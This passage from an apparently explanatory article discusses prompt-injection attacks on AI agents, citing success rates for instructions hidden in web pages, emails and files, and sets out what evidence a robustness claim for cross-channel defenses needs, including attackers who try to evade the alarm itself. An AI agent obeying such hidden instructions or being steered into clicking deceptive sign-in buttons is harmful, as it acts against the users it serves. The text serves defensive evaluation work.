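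TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of attacks succeeded when they came in the user's own messages, compared with 3.77% when they were hidden in material such as web pages, emails and files. The second kind of attack reaches an agent through its extra channels. The attacks came from a model that OpenAI had trained to find such weaknesses, so the percentages are not the chance of a real breach.

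None of these figures separates instructions in images from instructions in text, or shows what comparing channels contributed. They also don't contradict the 92% from AdaptiveVPI, because an agent can ignore every hidden instruction and still click a sign-in button that seems to be part of its task.

### What a claim of robustness requires

A failed attack doesn't prove that a defense is robust, because the attacker may not have tried hard enough. A claim that a check between channels is robust needs at least the following evidence.

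- The attacker knows what the check reads and how it decides, and can try repeatedly. The results show how success grows with the number of attempts.
- The attack works directly against the alarm. An attempt counts as a success only if it achieves its aim without setting off the alarm.
- The attacker can change every channel that a real attacker could reach, all at once, and can also target the checker and anything it doesn't compare.
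- The attacks include automated search and skilled people, at least some of whom had no part in designing the defense.
- The results include the success rate without the defense, the false positive rate at the same threshold, and the worst case as well as the average.
- If the designers change the check in response, the attacker gets another turn.

Developers already do some of this. The table of contents of a June 2026 Anthropic system card lists outside testers, a live program that pays people for successful attacks, and separate tests with adaptive attackers for coding, computer use and browsing. FlowGuard's evaluation includes false positives and the attack success rate without the defense, but its designers ran the adaptive tests themselves and never attacked the anomaly score directly. AdaptiveVPI let outsiders repeatedly attack the actual alarms, but none of its defenses was described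 as comparing a page's code with its screenshot.
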